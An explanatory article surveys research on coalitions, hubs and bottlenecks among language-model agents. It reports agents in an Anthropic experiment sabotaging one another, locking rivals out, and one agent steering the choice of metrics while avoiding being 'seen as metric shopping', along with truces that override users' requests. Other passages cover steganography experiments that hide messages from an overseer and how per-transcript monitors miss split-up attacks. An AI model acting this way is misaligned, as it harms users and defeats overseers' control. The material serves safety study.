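# Coalitions and bottlenecks that emerge among AI agents, and how to test for them

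## Planned and unplanned structure among AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, sending messages and acting on its surroundings. Agents that share an environment form a group with a structure, in which some give instructions, some supply information, and some depend on others for both. Designers plan some of this structure, and some forms while the agents run. The unplanned part can include coalitions, which are subsets of agents more strongly tied to one another than to the rest, and bottlenecks, which are agents or shared resources whose failure, capture or overload stops or misleads the group. Finding such structure became urgent in 2026, when OpenAI agents under test coordinated over channels nobody had meant them to have and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. This was one of the incidents behind Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent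 Safety Incidents* (2026).

### Agents, orchestrators and channels

Most current agents run on a large language model, a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) describe the ordinary software around the model as scaffolding. It turns the model's output into actions, feeds observations back in, gives access to outside tools and keeps some memory of earlier steps. Organisations have mundane reasons to run several agents together. For example, an agent that processes new hires has to coordinate with one that sets up computer accounts and another that handles payroll, and the work goes faster if they exchange messages directly.

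The planned structure of a group is the set of roles, channels and lines of authority that its designers chose. A channel is any way one agent's output can reach another, intended or not, including shared files as well as chats. In one common plan, a central agent, the orchestrator, splits a job into parts, hands each part to a specialised delegate and assembles the results. A swarm has no centre, and its agents talk in many directions at once. In a looser arrangement, each department's agent keeps its own long-running task and has to find the others and negotiate with them. An orchestrator is a bottleneck by design, so the designers know that the delegates depend on it. Reid and colleagues point out that if the orchestrator divides the task badly, every delegate inherits the error, and the delegates generally do not see enough of the task to notice.

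The actual structure is who influences, informs or depends on whom when the agents run. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, followed the AI Village, a long-running project of the research initiative AI Digest, as an outside observer. The paper describes 27 agents that work eight hours a day with a group chat, email, shared documents and a memory file each. When one agent announces that it is wrapping up for the day, others do the same, so a chat message has the effect of an instruction. Planned authority can also fail. During a game about sabotage, the agents voted out one agent after a technical failure. An administrator explained the next day that the fault had been real, and the agents acknowledged this but decided that the vote should stand. These field observations, made without a control group, show that such departures from the plan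 happen, but not how often.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) treats groups of AI agents as networks and lists rewiring, a change in which agents interact, among their dangers. Agents may come to favour partners that answer faster, cost less or happen to be compatible, and over time this preference can give an AI system a "more critical and central role than intended". The paper's harmless example is an online forum where bots meant to enrich the discussion ended up talking to each other and sidelining the people.

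A coalition is defined by the ties among its members, whatever their motives. Two programming agents that often swap drafts because their modules are adjacent may well form one. Collusion is coordination against the interests or rules of those the agents work for or are judged by. Hammond and colleagues note that collusion has no universal definition, but it usually means secretive cooperation at someone else's expense, and is explicit if the parties communicate and tacit if they do not. These criteria are harder to apply to AI, because a simple trading program hardly has intentions, and agents can signal in ways people do not recognise, which blurs the line between communicating and not communicating. A map of ties alone therefore cannot show which groups do harm, since a coalition may be innocent and agents may collude without exchanging messages. *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of collusion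 among language models in markets, draws on a taxonomy by Idowu and colleagues in describing the boundary between harmful collusion and beneficial cooperation as an open challenge.

### Three senses of "unseen"

People often call unplanned structure "hidden", but the word covers situations that need different remedies. In the mildest case, the structure is only missing from the design. For example, no diagram of the AI Village contains a rule about who ends the working day, but anyone who reads the chat can see the pattern in who does.

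Structure can also be invisible in any single agent's transcript, the record of what the agent read, wrote and did. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group, GTG-1002, had used its model Claude for an espionage campaign. The attackers had Claude break the work into subtasks that looked benign, and other Claude agents carried them out. The harm came from the combination of subtasks and wasn't visible in any one of them. Anderson, who recounts the case, adds that Makins and colleagues have demonstrated more generally that monitoring the trajectories of individual agents fails against attacks of this kind. Anderson knows of no current monitoring protocol that works any other way. Human attackers planned this structure, so even a planned structure can go undetected by a monitor that reads one transcript at a time.

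Structure among agents is hardest to detect when it is invisible in all outward behaviour, so that even an observer who pools every transcript finds nothing wrong. The usual candidate is steganography, the hiding of a message inside innocent text. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Motwani and colleagues in which one language model had to pass a secret to another without an equally capable overseer noticing. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time, GPT-3.5 18% and Mixtral 8x7B 16%, while the older GPT-2 showed no ability to do it. Success rose when sender and receiver shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. The experimenters had asked for the secret message, so the result shows ability rather than inclination, and the models date from 2023 or before.

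A steganographic message is still in the text, so a better overseer might find it. But if two agents are disposed to support each other and have not yet had occasion to, no text will show it. Only examining their internal states, or running a test that creates the occasion, could reveal the disposition.

### Why safe agents can make an unsafe group

Developers mostly test agents one at a time, but as Reid and colleagues write, "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents". They imagine a manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads a bar chart and takes 10.5 thousand units for 105 thousand. The other agents do their own jobs properly, but they rely on the wrong number. The purchasing agent calculates the materials for 105,000 units and pays extra for rush delivery, and the agents that plan production and shipping use the same number.

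The same thing can happen without any conspicuous mistake. In an experiment by Hammond and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 news articles, and GPT-3.5 then rewrote the articles repeatedly in different styles. GPT-3.5 could answer about 96% of the questions from the text at the start, but fewer than 60% by the eighth rewrite. The loss averaged roughly five percentage points per rewrite, which someone checking any one rewrite might easily miss. A newer model would probably lose less at each step, but the losses would still compound.

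Their taxonomy classifies group failures by whether the agents share objectives and whether anyone wants them to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to act compatibly. To produce it, the researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American convention of pulling right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian convention of pulling left. Each copy followed its own convention, and the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

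Conflict, in a broad sense, arises when agents with different but overlapping goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for the others. GovSim, a benchmark by Piatti and colleagues, tests whether language models can share a fishing lake, a common pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models in the original study kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. Collusion is cooperation between agents that were meant to compete, such as rival sellers, or to act independently, such as a worker and the reviewer of its work.

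This taxonomy sorts failures by incentive, which leaves bottlenecks outside it, since a group can hang on one agent whatever its members want. Hammond and colleagues handle such cases under a separate heading, that of risk factors. They list seven:

- information asymmetries
- network effects
- selection pressures
- destabilising dynamics
- problems of commitment and trust
- emergent agency
- multi-agent security

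Bottlenecks fall mainly under network effects, where a small change in which agents are connected can alter how the whole network behaves. Emergent agency covers goals or abilities that only the group has. A coalition can contribute to any of the incentive failures. It may collude against its employer, fight a rival coalition, or just settle on a convention that the other agents do not share.

A group of agents can be safer or less safe, and more or less capable, than tests of its members would predict, so the group itself has to be measured. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that collusion, cascading failures and information leaks cannot be predicted from evaluations of single agents. Anderson is more cautious, and grants that a test of one agent might in theory draw out the same worrying behaviour, but says it cannot show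 how a wider swarm would develop or what it would be able to do. Reid and colleagues observe that groups sometimes do better than their members, because agents that vote or average their answers can correct one another's errors. In results from Anthropic that Anderson cites, coordinating agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as independent agents did for the same amount of text processed.

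### From choosing coalitions to discovering them

Since the 1990s, computer scientists have studied how to make software agents form coalitions on purpose, rather than how to detect coalitions that emerge unplanned. *Methods for task allocation via agent coalition formation* (Shehory and Kraus, 1998) gives algorithms that lead agents to form coalitions and assign each coalition a task, where some tasks are beyond any single agent. It also covers the case where an agent may belong to several coalitions at once.

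*Coalition Structure Generation*, a survey by Rahwan, Michalak and colleagues (2015), gives the standard definitions. A coalition is any non-empty subset of the agents. A coalition structure divides all the agents into coalitions that do not overlap, such as {a1}, {a2, a3}, {a4, a5} for five agents. In the simpler version of the theory, a function v gives each coalition a value that depends only on its members. The value of a structure is the sum of its coalitions' values, here v({a1}) + v({a2, a3}) + v({a4, a5}), and the problem is to find the structure with the highest total. Agents may bargain their way to a structure, or a system designer may impose one. Searching for the best structure takes a lot of computation because the number of structures grows quickly, from 15 for four agents to 52 for five and 115,975 for ten.

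With language-model agents, the problem is reversed. Nobody has the function v or chooses the partition. The agents have already formed groups, and an observer has to infer those groups from the agents' messages, actions and perhaps internal states. *An Anytime Algorithm for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (2014) comes close to this question when it points out that a designer who knows the best structure can judge how good the current one is. But that comparison assumes the designer can see the current structure, which is what the observer here is trying to find out. There may also be no clean partition, because ties vary in strength and an agent can belong to two groups.

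As in the old problem, there are too many possible divisions to check one by one. The 27 agents of the AI Village could divide into coalitions in more than 10^20 ways, so observers need measures that point to likely divisions.

### Five agents and one hub

A graph is a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). Here each node is an agent, and an edge joins two agents that can message each other (in the planned graph) or that did (in the actual one). A hub is an agent through which most information or decisions pass, and betweenness centrality measures how much an agent occupies that position. For each pair of other agents, one finds the fraction of the shortest routes between them (there may be several of equal length) that pass through the agent. Averaging these fractions over all pairs gives a normalised score between 0 and 1.

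Suppose the designers of five agents, A to E, let all of them message one another. Every pair has a direct line, so no shortest route passes through a third agent and every agent's betweenness is 0. In the log of a week's work, however, A, B, C and D write only to E, and E answers each of them. Those four agents form six pairs (AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD), and the only route within each pair runs through E, so E's normalised betweenness is 6/6, or 1. Removing E from the graph of actual messages would leave the other four with no links to one another, although they would keep all six direct lines in the planned graph.

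No agent in this example has broken a rule. A review of permissions would find nothing wrong, because the channels between the agents were open but unused. Losing E might not stop the work, since the other four might start writing to each other once E was gone. The log shows the agents' habit, but not whether they depend on E. Finding out requires a perturbation test, which removes, replaces or corrupts one agent or channel and measures how the group's behaviour changes.

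The score also depends on what goes into the graph. If E only received messages and never answered, its betweenness would be 0 in a version of the measure that accounts for direction, even though E would still receive every message. If A and B also traded notes through a shared file, only five of the six pairs would need E, and its score would fall to 5/6, about 0.83. A log that left out the file would exaggerate E's position and miss the link between A and B, the closest thing to a coalition in the group. An edge also doesn't prove influence, since the four might be sending E routine status reports that it never acts on.

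Agents' actions can also reveal a tie between them, even when no messages are on record. Mutual information measures how much knowing one agent's behaviour reduces uncertainty about another's. Suppose A and B each approve half of a long series of requests and reject the other half. If their choices are independent, knowing A's decision doesn't help predict B's, and the mutual information is 0. If they always match, A's decision is enough to predict B's with certainty, and the mutual information is 1 bit, the information in one toss of a fair coin. It is also 1 bit if they always disagree, because the measure captures dependence rather than agreement. If they match nine times in ten, it is about 0.53 bits.

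Agents can have high mutual information without forming a coalition. Hammond and colleagues note that two decisions can become correlated only if information passes between the systems that determine them. A common cause can produce this correlation as well as a conversation can. Agents that read the same price feed, or run on the same model, may match closely without any tie between them. Coupling is the dependence that remains after accounting for common inputs and common training, so estimating it requires a baseline, the result expected if the agents were not coordinating. Mutual information is also symmetrical, so it is the same whether A follows B or B follows A. Among the five agents above, A and B hear only from E, so a match between them may mean only that both are following E.

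## Groups in which one agent becomes the hub

The example of the five agents gave no reason why everything passed through E. Experiments from 2026 show two ways a group of language-model agents can end up with a hub like this. Agents that share a task may give their rights to one member of the group, while agents whose tasks conflict may fight until one has shut the others out.

### Agents that give their reading rights away

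HiddenBench contains 65 decision problems, each with three options. Every agent knows some of the facts, and these shared facts favour a wrong option. Other facts are scattered among the agents and favour the right option when combined. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. As a simplified example, suppose all four members of a hiring panel know the same three points in favour of Ann, and each also knows one point in favour of Ben that the others don't. Each member knows three points for Ann and one for Ben, but the panel as a whole knows four for Ben and three for Ann.

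He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, gave HiddenBench to groups of four agents running Qwen3.8-27B. The agents posted messages on a shared board, and a tool let them copy their private facts there word for word. Each agent had the right to open one message from another agent and could transfer that right. An agent that collected enough rights could read every fact, and only such an agent could post an analysis, which the software then delivered to all four. The agents had the same prompt and tools, and nobody told them which one should collect the rights.

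To find the hubs, a program searched the record of each group's work for the first agent to hold every private fact without having relied on a delivered analysis. It then traced the messages that had brought the facts to that agent. This is a better test than counting messages, because an agent can receive many messages and still miss a decisive fact.

One agent became a hub in 34.5% of the records. Groups that could transfer rights chose correctly 67.7% of the time, compared with 49.6% for groups that could not. He et al. credit this 18-point gain to the hub, which answers about as well as a single agent that has all the facts from the start. That can't be the whole explanation unless hubs formed mainly on problems that the groups would otherwise have got wrong. If hubs had formed on a typical mix of problems, and accuracy in the other records had stayed at 49.6%, the records with a hub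 would have needed an accuracy of 102%. Transfers took place in 61% of records, so many groups concentrated some of their rights without producing a hub, and that may also have helped.

The gain required many tokens, the fragments of text that a model writes. He and colleagues calculate how many agents working alone could have run on the same number of tokens.

| How the group was organised | Correct answers | Cost, in independent agents |
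|---|---|---|
| No transfers | 49.6% | 20.3 |
| Transfers allowed | 67.7% | 21.3 |
| Transfers allowed, with a planning round | 82.2% | 18.3 |
| Hub appointed by the researchers | 86.3% | 11.3 |
| Prompt that the model wrote from the rules (56 of the 65 problems) | 87.9% | 9.2 |

Groups that organised themselves cost nearly twice as much as groups in which a planned hub received all the reading rights at the outset. He and colleagues attribute this to agents negotiating over transfers and waiting for the hub. But the groups without transfers cost almost as much, even though they had nothing to negotiate. An experimental rule may partly explain this. No agent could submit an answer before the sixteenth step unless an analysis had arrived, so a group without a hub had to keep going until then.

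The paper also applies a harsher standard, the chance that at least one of several independent agents run on the same budget would find the right answer. A self-organised group's budget would cover 21 independent agents, which gives a chance of about 80%, well above the group's 67.7%. The planned hub uses a smaller budget and scores 86.3%, above the standard of about 73% for that budget. The standard is harsh because someone would still have to pick the right answer out of the 21, and most agents working alone choose the wrong option.

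The planning round gave the agents two steps to agree on roles before they read anything. It raised accuracy by almost 15 points over transfers alone and brought the groups to within four points of the planned hub. The standard error of the remaining gap is about three points, so the two may be equally accurate, though the planned hub still used considerably fewer resources.

### A hub that follows from the rules

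He and colleagues also had the model write instructions for its own group. In one version, it saw only the rules, with no records of earlier groups' results. The prompt it wrote described the same hub as prompts it had revised over four generations of practice problems. Groups that followed the rules-only prompt scored 87.9%, against 69.0% for self-organised groups on the same 56 problems, and used less than half as many tokens. The two sets of runs come from different batches, so the gap is only approximate.

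The paper calls an organisation emergent when identical agents form it themselves under local rules. The hub meets this definition, since nobody planned or appointed one, but a careful reader of the rules could have predicted it. The researchers had made reading rights transferable, reserved analysis for an agent that held every fact, and arranged for the analysis to reach everybody. Under those rules a hub is close to the obvious solution, and the model arrived at it from the text alone.

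This suggests a simple check for designers. Before running a group, they can give a model the rules and ask how it would organise the agents. The answer won't be a complete forecast, because Qwen3.8-27B could describe the hub but its groups formed one in only about a third of records. The most likely reason is that identical agents that all see the advantage of a hub still have to agree on which of them it will be. The large gain from the planning round fits this explanation, and so does the token count. In groups with a planning round, coordination took 67% of the tokens on the 56 problems, and most of that went on negotiating transfers.

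Three other Qwen models, one with 35 billion parameters, formed no hubs under the same conditions, and neither did GLM-4.5-Air. Agents running OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b transferred rights in 37% of records but produced a hub in only 4.5%. So far, the finding that hubs form spontaneously rests on one model out of six, under one set of rules. Swapping one model for another may change a group's structure even if its rules stay the same.

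A further variant gives stronger evidence of emergent structure. He and colleagues capped the rights each agent could hold, so that no agent could collect enough to read every message it needed directly. The agents then built relays, in which one agent reads some of the facts and passes them on to another. Accuracy was 73.2% with the prompt written from the rules and 84.0% with the prompt revised through practice, so the model had learned something about organising relays from practice that it had not got from the rules. This kind of structure is harder to foresee, and a designer would probably have to run the group to find it.

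### Agents that shut the others out

The HiddenBench agents shared a goal, so they lost nothing by giving up a right. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes an experiment in which the agents could not all succeed. Three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, had to convert the same program on a shared fourth machine to different programming languages: Rust, Go and TypeScript. None of them knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model.

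Every model Anthropic tested soon concluded that the other agents were obstructing its work on purpose, and began to sabotage them. Anthropic calls this a turf war and sorts the outcomes into four kinds. A run ends by force when one agent locks the others out, by passivity when all but one refuse to continue, and by truce when all three agree to a resolution. The remaining runs never settle.

With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended by force or were still unsettled when time ran out, with dozens in the second group. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

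These labels describe only how a run ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out, later reversed the lockout and then agreed to a truce. These runs count as truces even though one agent had sole control for a while, so the 98% figure does not mean that 98% of the groups avoided a takeover. Anthropic says that the Mythos models often locked the others out before resolving the conflict, and that a more capable model may resort to force sooner.

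The label also doesn't show who controls the program afterwards. Force and passivity both leave one agent in charge, and a truce can do the same. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents agreed to compare the performance of the versions and keep the best. In one run, the agent working in Rust expected to win under the measures it was proposing, and it reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other two agents accepted defeat and handed over the code.

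That agreement ended the fight, but it set aside what two users had asked for. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiments, objects that the right to decide whether the work was acceptable had passed from the users to the agents. An agreement that overrides the users comes close to collusion, even if the agents make it to stop a conflict. The contest also blurs the line between consent and force, because the losers agreed to give way when the alternative was more sabotage.

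A takeover of this kind may not appear in a graph of messages. An agent can lock the others out without messaging them, so its betweenness could be 0 even while it controls everything that happens on the shared machine. The takeover would show up in a record of who has access to what over time. Checking access only at the end of the four hours would miss a lockout that an agent had already reversed.

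The experiment shows how such a conflict can unfold once it has begun. The shares don't measure how often agents fight in practice, because the researchers created the conflict by assigning incompatible tasks. Every agent was also a Claude model. Anthropic writes that behaviour in a real deployment inspired the design, but doesn't describe a specific case.

### What a group gains from having the facts in one place

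Another of Anthropic's experiments shows why a group might be better off with a hub. Groups of four agents chose between two options in matters such as hiring, investment or buying property. As in HiddenBench, the facts that all four knew pointed to the wrong option, and individual agents held the decisive facts. The agents discussed each case and then voted, in 400 episodes per model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the right option about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models did so only 17–36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

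A hub could do at most as well as this single agent, which received every fact at the start. A hub has to collect the facts from agents that may not see why theirs matter. The largest possible gain from a hub is more than 60 points for the weaker models and about 15 for Mythos 5. A group therefore needs a hub less when its members share facts well without one, and at least one recent model does this much better than the rest.

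He et al. propose that discussion goes wrong because debating agents share conclusions drawn from a few of the facts, and readers adopt those conclusions instead of learning the facts they lack. On HiddenBench, groups of Qwen3.8-27B agents that debated for two rounds were right 68.8% of the time, compared with only 36.9% for groups that wrote freely on a shared board. A hub can avoid the problem by reading all the facts before any agent has argued for an answer.

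Agents can also avoid this problem without a hub. In a version of the task where reading rights were not scarce, the agents passed on only their private facts, and their accuracy rose to 95.9%. A single agent with all the facts and an equal token budget reached 94.2%. The hub in the reading experiment therefore made up for a shortage that the researchers had created. When every agent can read every fact, a hub may make the group depend on one agent and bring little benefit. But real groups do face such shortages, because a model can take in only so much text at once, and having dozens of agents read everything quickly becomes expensive.

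### What a group loses when its hub is weak

The drawback of a hub is that the group's answer can be no better than the hub's. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, using groups they had designed to have a hub. Seven agents judged whether each of 448 news claims was true or false. Editors at the fact-checking site Snopes had already assessed the claims. In a star network, six outer agents each sent the hub a verdict, a confidence score and a short justification, but could not talk to each other. The hub read their reports and formed its own verdict, and a formula combined all seven verdicts into the group's answer.

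In the formula, a number α between 0 and 1 sets how heavily the hub weighs its own verdict. The hub's verdict has a weight of α times its confidence, and each outer agent's verdict has a weight of (1 − α) times that agent's confidence. The answer is "false" if the "false" verdicts carry at least half the total weight. If all seven agents are equally confident, the hub has one vote among seven at α = 0.5. At α = 0.75 its verdict counts as much as three others, so the hub and two allies outweigh the remaining four agents by five to four. At α = 0 the hub's verdict doesn't count, and at α = 1 only its verdict counts, although it has still read the reports.

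When all seven agents were GPT-4o, the hub's final answer was right for 69% of claims at α = 0, 82% at α = 0.75 and 77% at α = 1. GPT-4o working alone scored 70%. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.3 also did best at α = 0.75, with 80% each. So the hub needed to rely on its own judgement more than on any single report, but it did worse when the formula ignored the outer agents. Han and colleagues describe the hub's accuracy as rising steadily with α, but their own results show it falling at α = 1. A hierarchy with two middle agents between four outer agents and the hub was one to five points less accurate than the star at α = 0.75. Han and colleagues report only that their standard errors are below nine points, so differences this small may be noise.

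The hub's influence is harder to measure than its accuracy. At α = 0.75 in the star, 79% to 87% of the outer agents agreed with the final answer, depending on the model. The outer agents reported first and never saw the hub's decision, so this agreement shows how often the hub followed them or reached the same conclusion independently. It does not show that they followed the hub, although Han and colleagues treat it as a measure of conformity. The hub's power over the group came from the rule that its answer was final.

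The clearest evidence of dependence comes from groups that mixed models. The researchers gave the hub and half of the outer agents one model, and the other half a different one, with α at 0.75:

| Hub and one half | Other half | Hub's accuracy | Agreement with the hub's own model | Agreement with the other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | 82% | 87% | 74% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | 77% | 81% | 69% |
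| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 8B | 80% | 86% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 72% |

In both pairs, the group did better with the stronger model at the centre than at the edge. When GPT-3.5 was the hub, it was right 77% of the time, the same as the average for the GPT-4o agents that reported to it. Combining six reports therefore made the group no more accurate than a typical GPT-4o agent alone.

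The weaker hub also agreed more often with agents running its own model, although the GPT-4o agents were more accurate (77% against 73%). Han and colleagues found the same bias in all six pairings they tried, and suggest that a hub is more receptive to reasoning that resembles its own. But copies of one model would often agree even if the hub had read no reports. Recording the hub's verdict before it reads them would provide a baseline for separating the two explanations. If reading the reports increases the hub's agreement with its own model more than its agreement with the other model, the hub is favouring reports from its own model.

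A group without a hub was not clearly better. When all seven GPT-4o agents exchanged verdicts until they agreed, they reached 85% accuracy after an average of 3.4 rounds, compared with the star's 82% in a single round. With GPT-3.5, the star was more accurate, at 80% to 78%. Agents that all exchanged verdicts also sometimes converged on a wrong answer with high confidence. Han and colleagues chose these older models so that the claims would postdate their training. They expect stronger models to show the same pattern at higher accuracy, but did not test this.

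Even a strong hub depends on what the other agents report. Anthropic tested this with a listener agent that made decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the listener that a source might be unreliable. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. As the rate of lying increased, Mythos 5's accuracy on the routes stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy dropped to 62%.

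Honest reports can mislead a hub too. When the HiddenBench agents attached comments to the facts they shared, accuracy was 88.1%, compared with 95.9% when they shared facts alone. In one record, He and colleagues found an argument that misled even the agent that held every fact. A hub that receives opinions along with facts can make the same error that causes discussion to fail, and then pass it to the whole group.

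### A chief executive in the prompt

Designers can try to create a hub by naming one. Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents build a web-based text fantasy game. Each swarm had 12 hours, a forum and a shared store of code. The researchers compared three prompts. The first told the agents to form teams and work together. The second specified the types of team, such as core programming, artistic direction and play-testing. The third made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

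The choice of prompt made little difference. The games were bad under all three, with interfaces nobody could understand and a pace unsuited to human players. The choice of model mattered much more to how the agents worked. In swarms of 80, agents running Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests (proposals to add code to the common version), and those running Opus 4.6 opened 980. They merged few, because the proposals often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them.

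Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their proposals, but largely by working separately. Anthropic measured code sharing as the proportion of code written by others in the files an agent worked on, giving more weight to files where the agent had written more itself. By this measure, the typical agent running either model shared very little code and worked in a silo. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a fair amount of shared code. Silos are nearly the opposite of a hub, because they leave few connections in the code for any one agent to mediate, and they formed in swarms whose prompts asked for teamwork.

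Anthropic's results don't show that hierarchy is unhelpful to AI agents. Anthropic averaged its measures of merging and sharing over the three prompts, so we can't tell whether having a chief executive changed either one. It also doesn't report how many assignments the chief executive gave or how many the other agents carried out. The agents may have ignored the chief executive, or they may have obeyed and built a bad game because the chief executive had no better idea than they did of what makes a game enjoyable.

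*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* argues for a version of the first explanation. It notes that the chief executive was a role in a prompt and could not cancel work, control a budget or refer an unclear question to a human. It argues that an orchestrator with real control over the other agents could have prevented the turf war by settling on one language before the work began. This is plausible and fits the HiddenBench result, where the planned hub had actual reading rights and did well. But no swarm in the game experiment had a chief with such powers, so the two kinds of chief have not been compared there. Logging each assignment alongside what the agent did next would show whether anyone obeyed. Replacing the chief's assignments with arbitrary ones in some runs would then show whether its judgement affected the game.

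## Agents that behave alike without being allied

A group can also fail because all its agents do the same thing at the same time, even when no agent has the special position that a hub or lockout gives it. In an early version of the game-building experiment, 30 agents running the same model came online together, which left them little chance to copy one another, yet 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the shared code) called "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop where Anthropic gave no guidance on subject matter, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

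### Copies that make the same choice

Anthropic explains that agents differ only in their model, their scaffolding and their context, which is whatever the agent has in front of it when it acts. If these match, agents tend to act alike even when they have a huge range of options. The examples don't show how much each factor contributes. Giving one model several prompts, and several models the same prompt, would help to separate their effects. Anthropic expects agents in real deployments to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude. It still expects them to behave more alike than people would, though it reports no comparable experiment with people.

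Agents can behave identically and still work against each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the others do, but everyone does worse if all defect than if all cooperate. When Anthropic had agents play the game repeatedly and allowed them to talk, the agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which ruined their rewards. An observer who only counted matching moves might have taken them for close allies.

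Uniform behaviour can also create a bottleneck. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. When they had no other means of coordinating, they set up background programs that contacted the system 30 times a second to get their jobs through. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

The bottleneck here is the queue, and no agent is a hub. As with a lockout, a graph of messages may not show the problem. If 20 agents sent equal shares of the requests, removing one would leave 95% of the load and the queue would stay jammed, so a perturbation test that removed agents one at a time would miss the problem. The test would have to change many copies at once, for example by making half of them wait longer between requests.

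*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) lists charging slots, relay bandwidth and traffic priority as resources that AI agents compete for, and a similar rush could happen over any of these. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on how to share a resource, but adds that its success would depend on the agents' prompts, motivations and model. A forum would also give the agents a way to communicate, and so a chance to form ties they didn't have before.

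### A pull towards the majority

Agents that see one another's choices can also become alike by following the majority. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) measured how strong this tendency is.

Half the agents in a group start with one meaningless label and half with another. A program picks an agent at random and shows it a list of all the others, under random names, with the label each one currently supports. The agent then chooses a label to support. It doesn't see its own previous choice and remembers nothing from earlier turns. The prompt doesn't ask for agreement or offer a reward. Models often prefer one label to another, so the program keeps swapping the two at random to cancel out the preference.

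In groups of 50 agents averaging ten turns each, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached complete agreement in all 20 simulations, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

One formula describes nearly all the models. Let m be the lead of the first label: the number of agents supporting it minus the number supporting the other, divided by the size of the group. The lead runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the group is evenly split. The probability that an agent picks the first label is approximately

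P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force. Of the ten models whose curves they plotted, only GPT-3.5 Turbo did not fit.

Suppose 30 of 50 agents support the first label, so m is 0.2. If β is 0, the next agent is equally likely to pick either label. If β is 1, it picks the first label about 60% of the time, which matches the label's existing share, so the lead doesn't tend to grow. If β is 3, it picks the first label 77% of the time, and the lead tends to grow with each turn.

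The same formula appears in the Curie–Weiss model, a simple description of a ferromagnet. Each atom has a spin that points up or down and tends to line up with the average of all the others, while heat disturbs the alignment. β is the inverse of the temperature. About as many spins point up as down when the magnet is hot (β below 1), but most point the same way when it is cold (β above 1), even without an outside magnetic field.

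The lead, m, settles where m = tanh(βm). At β = 1.5 the lead is about 0.86, so roughly 93% of the agents would support one label and 7% the other. Complete agreement needs a stronger pull. In a nearly unanimous group of N agents, each agent picks the minority label with a probability of about e^(−2β), so about N × e^(−2β) agents dissent at any time. That number falls below one once β exceeds ½ ln N, the threshold that De Marzo and colleagues derive. This threshold is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

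For most of the models, β eventually falls as the group grows, while the threshold rises, and the two cross at a critical group size. Below this size, the time needed to agree grows slowly with the number of agents, but above it the time grows exponentially, and in practice the group never agrees. De Marzo and colleagues estimate a critical size of about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, though only one run of GPT-4 Turbo used 1,000 agents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group in the study, so its critical size is unknown.

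These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their limits can't be carried over to current ones. In the study, the critical size rose steeply with a model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The weakening in large groups doesn't seem to come from trouble with long lists, because the models did about equally well on simple counting tasks regardless of the list's length.

In a further simulation, 150 agents running Llama 3 70B failed to agree, so the program split them by opinion and restarted the process in each group. After repeated splits, the remaining groups were small enough to stay unanimous. The program had separated the agents, and none remembered which others it had sided with before, though someone who saw only the final groups might take them for coalitions.

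Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that the experiment had no correct answer, no differences in what the agents knew, and no practical consequences. The agents could base their choices only on what the others chose, so the experiment doesn't show how readily they would abandon their own evidence.

### When the majority outweighs a preference

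In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure with 100 pairs of meaningful options, such as cats and dogs or renewable energy and fossil fuels. They tested nine models, including the more recent GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They turned the models' step-by-step reasoning off or down to a minimum, so the results may not hold for agents that reason before answering.

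The formula needed one more term, a bias h towards one of the options:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

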